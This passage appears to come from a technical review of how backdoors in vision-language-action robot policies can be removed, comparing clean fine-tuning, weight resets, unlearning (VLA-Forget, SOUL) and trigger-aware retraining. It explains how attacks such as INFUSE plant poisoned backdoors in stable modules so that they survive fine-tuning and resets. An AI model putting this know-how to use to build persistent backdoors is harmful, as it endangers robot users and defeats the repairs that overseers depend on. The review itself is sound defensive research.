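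If the monitor saves the camera images from the moment of the alarm, a person may be able to see what set it off. If no test had found the backdoor, these could be the defender's first pictures of the trigger. The retraining method tested in *TMT* needs such pictures.

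## Does retraining or unlearning remove the behavior?

Retraining can remove a hidden behavior if the defender can show the policy the trigger during training. In one test, this raised the robot's success rate with the trigger in view from almost zero to more than 92%. A defender who knows what the robot did wrong but not what set it off can try unlearning, which changes a model's weights to remove a chosen behavior while keeping the rest. Two groups have developed unlearning methods for VLAs, but neither tested them on a planted physical trigger. A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the behavior can only try general repairs, such as further training on clean data, which at least one backdoor survives almost intact.

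### Why clean training leaves the trigger alone

Clean fine-tuning means training a suspect policy further on trusted demonstrations. Many users already fine-tune downloaded models to adapt them to their own robots, so it would be convenient if this also removed backdoors.

A very simple policy shows why it might not. Suppose the policy outputs a single number,

$$a = wx + bt$$

where $x$ is the ordinary content of the image and $t$ is 1 if the trigger is in view and 0 if it isn't. The weight $b$ is the strength of the backdoor. If the correct action is $a^*$ and the loss is $(a-a^*)^2$, training changes $b$ in proportion to

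$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b}=2\,(a-a^*)\,t$$

In trusted demonstrations, $t$ is always 0, so this gradient is 0 and never changes $b$, however long training lasts. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces $b$ only slowly. With a learning rate and a weight decay of 0.01 each, $b$ keeps 97% of its strength after 350 steps.

Demonstrations that show the trigger with the correct action, by contrast, shrink $b$ quickly. If the policy already acts correctly without the trigger, its error with the trigger is exactly $b$. Each step then shrinks $b$ by 2%, so less than a thousandth of it remains after 350 steps.

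Real networks store the response to a trigger in many weights that they also use for ordinary tasks, so clean fine-tuning can damage a backdoor as a side effect. The amount of damage depends on how far training moves those weights.

### Conflicting results for BadVLA

*BadVLA* tests clean fine-tuning by planting the backdoor in a policy trained on one LIBERO suite, then fine-tuning the policy on the other suites. Before fine-tuning, the policy completed none of the tasks in those suites. Afterward, it completed 70% to 100% of them without the trigger, and the attack success rate was 71% to 100%, with an average of 93%.

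All twelve published scores match what the *BadVLA* formula gives if the robot completed no triggered tasks. The formula also lowers the score when the policy does worse than the baseline on clean inputs, so even the lowest score doesn't mean that the backdoor weakened.

*Inject Once Survive Later* reports a very different result for the same attack, BadVLA. After clean fine-tuning of OpenVLA, the backdoor was much weaker, with an average attack success rate of 31.7%. The policies still completed only 62.2% of rollouts with the trigger, compared with 87.1% without it.

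The two studies may have differed in which layers the fine-tuning could change. BadVLA's training procedure freezes the altered layer while the rest of the model learns from clean data, and *Inject Once Survive Later* criticizes the attack for assuming that the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning. If the altered layer also stayed frozen during BadVLA's own tests, fine-tuning had little chance to weaken the backdoor. An ordinary user has no reason to freeze that layer. However, the weaker result comes from researchers who were presenting a rival attack and had an interest in showing that BadVLA fades.

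The small test on the industrial arm was the only one to evaluate clean fine-tuning as a deliberate defense on a real robot arm. After fine-tuning, the planted failure still appeared in 11 of 15 rollouts.

### A backdoor in the parts that barely change

INFUSE, the attack in *Inject Once Survive Later* (February 2026), is designed to survive when the user fine-tunes the whole model. The attacker tampers with a base model before its release and has no access to the user's data or training.

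The researchers first fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks. For each part of the model, they measured the average change in the weights, the same change adjusted for how strongly the loss depends on each weight, and the change in activations. The vision encoder, the language model and the projector, which passes visual features to the language model, changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's joint positions and produce its actions. The researchers therefore planted the backdoor only in the stable parts, using poisoned demonstrations with a blue mug as the trigger.

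For the LIBERO experiments, the researchers planted the hidden behavior using the 90 tasks outside the four usual suites, then fine-tuned on clean demonstrations from those four. They tested SpatialVLA in SimplerEnv, a simulator modeled on real robot setups. The table shows average success rates after clean fine-tuning, first without the trigger and then with it, followed by the attack success rate calculated with the *BadVLA* formula.

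| Model and setting | INFUSE, success | INFUSE, attack success | BadVLA, success | BadVLA, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 95.0% → 3.1% | 95.3% | 87.1% → 62.2% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 90.7% → 8.2% | 85.9% | 88.5% → 48.6% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 40.8% → 0.7% | 91.7% | 41.3% → 21.9% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 28.3% → 5.3% | 79.8% | 28.0% → 19.0% | 36.6% |

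The score on the real arm is less impressive than it looks because even an untampered policy completed only 29.3% of its tasks there. This left few successes that the mug's presence could turn into failures.

Fu and colleagues independently reproduced INFUSE on OpenVLA, including the clean fine-tuning. The robot failed all 2,000 triggered rollouts when no defense was running, which supports the simulated results.

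The best evidence that location matters comes from planting the backdoor in other parts of OpenVLA. After clean fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 42.2% when the researchers had trained the whole model on the poisoned data and 10.8% when they had trained only the parts that fine-tuning changes most. But location can't be the whole explanation, because BadVLA faded in the same study even though it alters the projector, which counts as a stable part. One possible reason is that BadVLA relies on later layers mishandling unfamiliar features, rather than teaching the policy a particular response. More training may help those layers handle the features correctly.

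The attack success rate counts only task failures, so it doesn't show whether the attacker's chosen movement survived fine-tuning. In an example trajectory from the study, fine-tuning partly corrected the arm's deviation. A user's fine-tuning might therefore erase the chosen movement but leave a policy that still fails whenever the mug is present.

*Inject Once Survive Later* suggests looking for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This seems unlikely to work by itself, because the same modules barely change in clean models, which is why the attack uses them. A user could force larger changes with a higher learning rate, but these modules contain most of what the model learned before fine-tuning, so this might weaken its general abilities.

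### Resetting or pruning weights

A defender can try to repair suspicious parts of the model instead of training the whole model further. One method, ΔW auditing, examines how the weights have changed and resets a share of the modules. Fu and colleagues applied it to two backdoored OpenVLA models with a reset ratio of 20%. They define residual attack success as the share of the policy's success without the trigger that is lost when the trigger is present.

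| Suite | BadVLA, success with trigger | BadVLA, residual attack success | INFUSE, success with trigger | INFUSE, residual attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.0% | 100.0% | 77.2% | 20.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.0% | 100.0% | 61.4% | 37.3% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| LIBERO-Long | 0.4% | 99.6% | 15.0% | 83.2% |
| Average | 0.1% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 60.1% |

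The reset had no effect on BadVLA. It worked fairly well against INFUSE on two suites and poorly on the others. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, INFUSE still had an attack success rate of 90.4% after 20% of the modules were reset. The two studies use different formulas, but that explains very little of the gap. The outcome may depend on whether the reset includes the modules that contain the backdoor.

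A defender without the trigger couldn't tell a successful reset from a failed one. On LIBERO-Spatial, where the reset removed most of INFUSE's effect, the success rate without the trigger was 97.6% before and after the reset. On LIBERO-Goal, where the backdoor survived, that rate fell only from 95.8% to 92.6%.

A reset also needs trustworthy weights to go back to. If the attacker tampered with the base model before its release, resetting a module to the downloaded weights would restore the backdoor. A user who has a trusted base model and trusted demonstrations could discard the suspect policy and train a new one.

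Another method, Fine-Pruning, removes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, since these may serve the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. Fu and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because some pruned policies could no longer do ordinary tasks and other runs lacked complete tests with and without the trigger. So there is no reliable figure for how often pruning removes a robot backdoor.

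### Unlearning a known bad behavior

An operator who has seen the robot misbehave has more information to use in removing the behavior, even without knowing the cause. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) proposes a method for removing a specified behavior from a VLA. It needs three sets of examples. The forget set shows the behavior to remove, and the retain set shows behavior to keep. The boundary set contains scenes and instructions that closely resemble those in the forget set but should still get the usual response.

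Training minimizes a sum of four losses,

$$L_r+\alpha L_v-\beta L_f-\gamma L_m$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. The forget loss $L_f$ is the ordinary imitation loss on the forget set. Because of its minus sign, training increases this loss and makes the unwanted actions less likely. $L_m$ measures how far the new predictions on the forget set are from the original ones, and training increases that too. The retain loss $L_r$ preserves the actions on the retain set, and $L_v$ keeps the visual features of the retain and boundary sets close to what they were.

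The method changes the vision encoder, the projector and the upper layers of the language model, in that order. In each part, it compares the gradients of the forget and retain losses to select layers that strongly affect the unwanted behavior but have less effect on everything else. It trains adapters for these layers and leaves the original weights frozen, so a user can undo the change.

Ranjan and Polyzou tested unlearning on OpenVLA with data from Open X-Embodiment. After unlearning, the robot completed 78% of its tasks and committed a safety violation, such as carrying out the forbidden action, in 5% of safety tests. Gradient ascent, which only increases the loss on the forget set, also reduced violations to 5%, but the robot then completed only 40% of its tasks. Violation rates were higher when the researchers edited only one part of the model, at 8% for the language model, 12% for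 the vision encoder and 15% for the projector.

VLA-Forget still considerably damaged the behavior it was supposed to keep. The policy's action-token accuracy on the retain set fell by 21 percentage points. The comparison leaves out the original policy's task success rate, so it's unclear how much unlearning reduced the robot's ability to complete tasks.

None of these tests involved a planted physical trigger. Ranjan and Polyzou use "triggered" to describe instructions that call for the unwanted behavior or contradict the scene. The behaviors they tried to remove included the response to certain prompts and the handling of blue objects.

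A developer who had found GoBA's poisoned demonstrations could use them as the forget set. Training would then discourage the arm from picking up the toxic box, but the objective would not specify what the arm should do instead when the box is present. A policy that moved the arm at random would score very well on forgetting. The developer could correct this by adding recordings in which the arm does its proper task with the box present, but only if they knew that the box was the trigger.

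An operator who knows only the unwanted movement faces a further problem, because that movement can also be part of normal work, as opening the gripper is in DropVLA. Unlearning would have to target only the openings at the wrong moment, using examples from recordings of the robot misbehaving. Those recordings would contain the visible trigger even if nobody had recognized it, so unlearning might also weaken the robot's response to the trigger, but this is untested.

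### Suppressing the features behind a failure

*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, October 2026) presents SOUL, an unlearning method that targets a policy's internal features instead of its actions. The paper studies state hallucination, in which a robot acts as if it had achieved something it hadn't. For example, the gripper closes on empty air, and the arm then moves the empty gripper to the basket and opens it.

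SOUL needs rollouts sorted into successes without hallucination, failures with it and other failures. Sparse autoencoders split the policy's activations into features at several depths, from the first layer of the language backbone to the last. For each feature, Lee and colleagues compared its average peak activity $\bar m$ across the three groups:

$$s^{\text{hall}}=\bar m_{\text{hallucination}}-\tfrac12\big(\bar m_{\text{success}}+\bar m_{\text{other failure}}\big)$$

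They computed this score separately for regions of the image such as the gripper and the target object. Together with a term that favors features absent from successful and other failed rollouts, it determined which five combinations of feature and region to suppress. A similar score determined five to strengthen. Training then adjusts adapters in the policy to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hallucination}}\Big[\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F} z_i^2\Big]-\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}\Big[\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R} z_i\Big]$$

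where $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ in its region, $F$ is the set to suppress and $R$ the set to strengthen. The autoencoders stay fixed.

The tests used pick-and-place tasks in LIBERO-Plus for OpenVLA and in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, for π0.5.

| Policy | Measure | Original | Gradient ascent | SOUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Rollouts with hallucination | 70.0% | 84.0% | 44.0% |
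| OpenVLA | Task completed | 26.0% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| π0.5 | Rollouts with hallucination | 40.0% | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| π0.5 | Task completed | 41.9% | 4.8% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the two policies, the share of rollouts with hallucination fell from 55.0% to 33.5%, and the share completed without hallucination rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. SOUL preserved 89% of previously good behavior. In 50 rollouts on a real Franka arm, the share of successes without hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points.

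Gradient ascent probably failed because it penalized every action in the failed rollouts, including normal ones such as reaching for the object. Targeting particular features is more selective. This would matter for GoBA because its hidden behavior also consists of normal movements.

Lee and colleagues didn't test SOUL on a backdoor, for which examples of the failure would be harder to collect. The original policies hallucinated in 40% to 70% of rollouts, whereas a backdoored policy shows the failure only when its trigger appears. With enough recordings of triggered failures, the same comparison might pick out features for the trigger object or the attacker's movement. Low activity in those features still wouldn't prove that the backdoor was gone, because the policy could learn to represent the object or movement in a way that the fixed autoencoder doesn't detect.

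### Retraining with a known trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can supply the missing counterexamples. *TMT* describes a method that needs no trusted policy, because a backdoored policy can already do its tasks when the trigger is absent.

The method makes two copies of the policy. The teacher stays frozen, and the student continues to learn. In simulation, the researchers set up each scene twice, once with the trigger and once without. The teacher sees only the scene without the trigger, but its actions control the robot in both, so the two scenes stay in step. The student learns to output the teacher's actions for both images:

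$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\pi_{\text{student}}(o,\ell)-\pi_{\text{teacher}}(o,\ell)\|^2+\|\pi_{\text{student}}(\tilde o,\ell)-\pi_{\text{teacher}}(o,\ell)\|^2\Big]$$

Here $o$ is the image without the trigger, $\tilde o$ is the matching image with it, and $\ell$ is the instruction. The first term preserves normal behavior. The second provides a training signal for changing the policy's response to the trigger, which clean fine-tuning can't provide.

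The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Long before and after this training.

| Attack | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after | With trigger, before | With trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA (white patch) | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| GoBA (toxic box) | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA (red dot and a word) | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 95.5% |

The retrained policies did about as well with the trigger as without it. However, the toxic box is the only trigger that is an object in the scene, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Small effects could also have gone unnoticed. If each GoBA figure comes from 500 rollouts, the trigger could still cause failure in up to about 2.6% of rollouts.

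Such pairs would be harder to collect on a real robot, because a physical scene can't be repeated exactly. A defender could instead record scenes with the trigger and paint it out of the images. The teacher would act on the edited images, and the student would learn to give the same actions for the originals. TrustVLA shows that a policy can often work from such inpainted images, but nobody has used them for retraining.

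Pictures of the trigger could come from a monitor's alarm or an investigation after an accident. Trigger inversion could in principle substitute for them, but it is unproven on robot policies. A defender with no pictures could place hundreds of ordinary objects in the paired scenes and train the student to ignore them, without having to identify the trigger. None of these studies tried this, and it would probably fail if the objects included neither the trigger nor anything similar.

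### Is the behavior gone or only suppressed?

A retrained policy that no longer responds to the trigger may have lost the hidden behavior, or it may have learned to suppress the behavior only in the scenes used for retraining. Telling these apart requires testing the policy with the trigger in other scenes.

One way to check whether the behavior remains is to alter the trigger. Some DropVLA and GoBA policies also responded to variants of their triggers, so retraining with one version of a trigger might not remove the response to the others. The *TMT* results cover only the original triggers.

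Another test is to fine-tune the repaired policy on clean data and then show it the trigger again. INFUSE suggests that a user's later training could erase the repair and bring the backdoor back if the backdoor is in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes and the repair is mostly in parts that it changes heavily. None of the repair studies reports this test, and the existing fine-tuning experiments started from policies whose backdoors were still active.

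A repair should also work on new tasks. INFUSE's backdoor was planted using 90 tasks and also worked on the 40 tasks in the other suites, so a repair that works only on familiar tasks would leave the robot open to attack on others. The *TMT* experiment used a single suite and reports no separate result for tasks left out of the retraining.

Ranjan and Polyzou ran a related check, although not on a backdoor. They stored the weights of the repaired policies at lower precision, as developers often do to run a model on a small computer. The rounding can undo small changes to the weights and bring back a behavior that unlearning had only covered up. With 4-bit weights, the rate of safety violations rose from 5% to 16% for the policy repaired with gradient ascent, and from 5% to 8% for the one repaired with VLA-Forget. They leave open whether VLA-Forget removes the underlying knowledge or mainly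 keeps the policy from expressing it.

A more direct test would be to retrain the repaired policy on one or two poisoned demonstrations and compare it with a policy that never had the backdoor. If the hidden behavior emerged much faster in the repaired policy, some of the link between the trigger object and the behavior must have survived the repair. None of these studies made that comparison.
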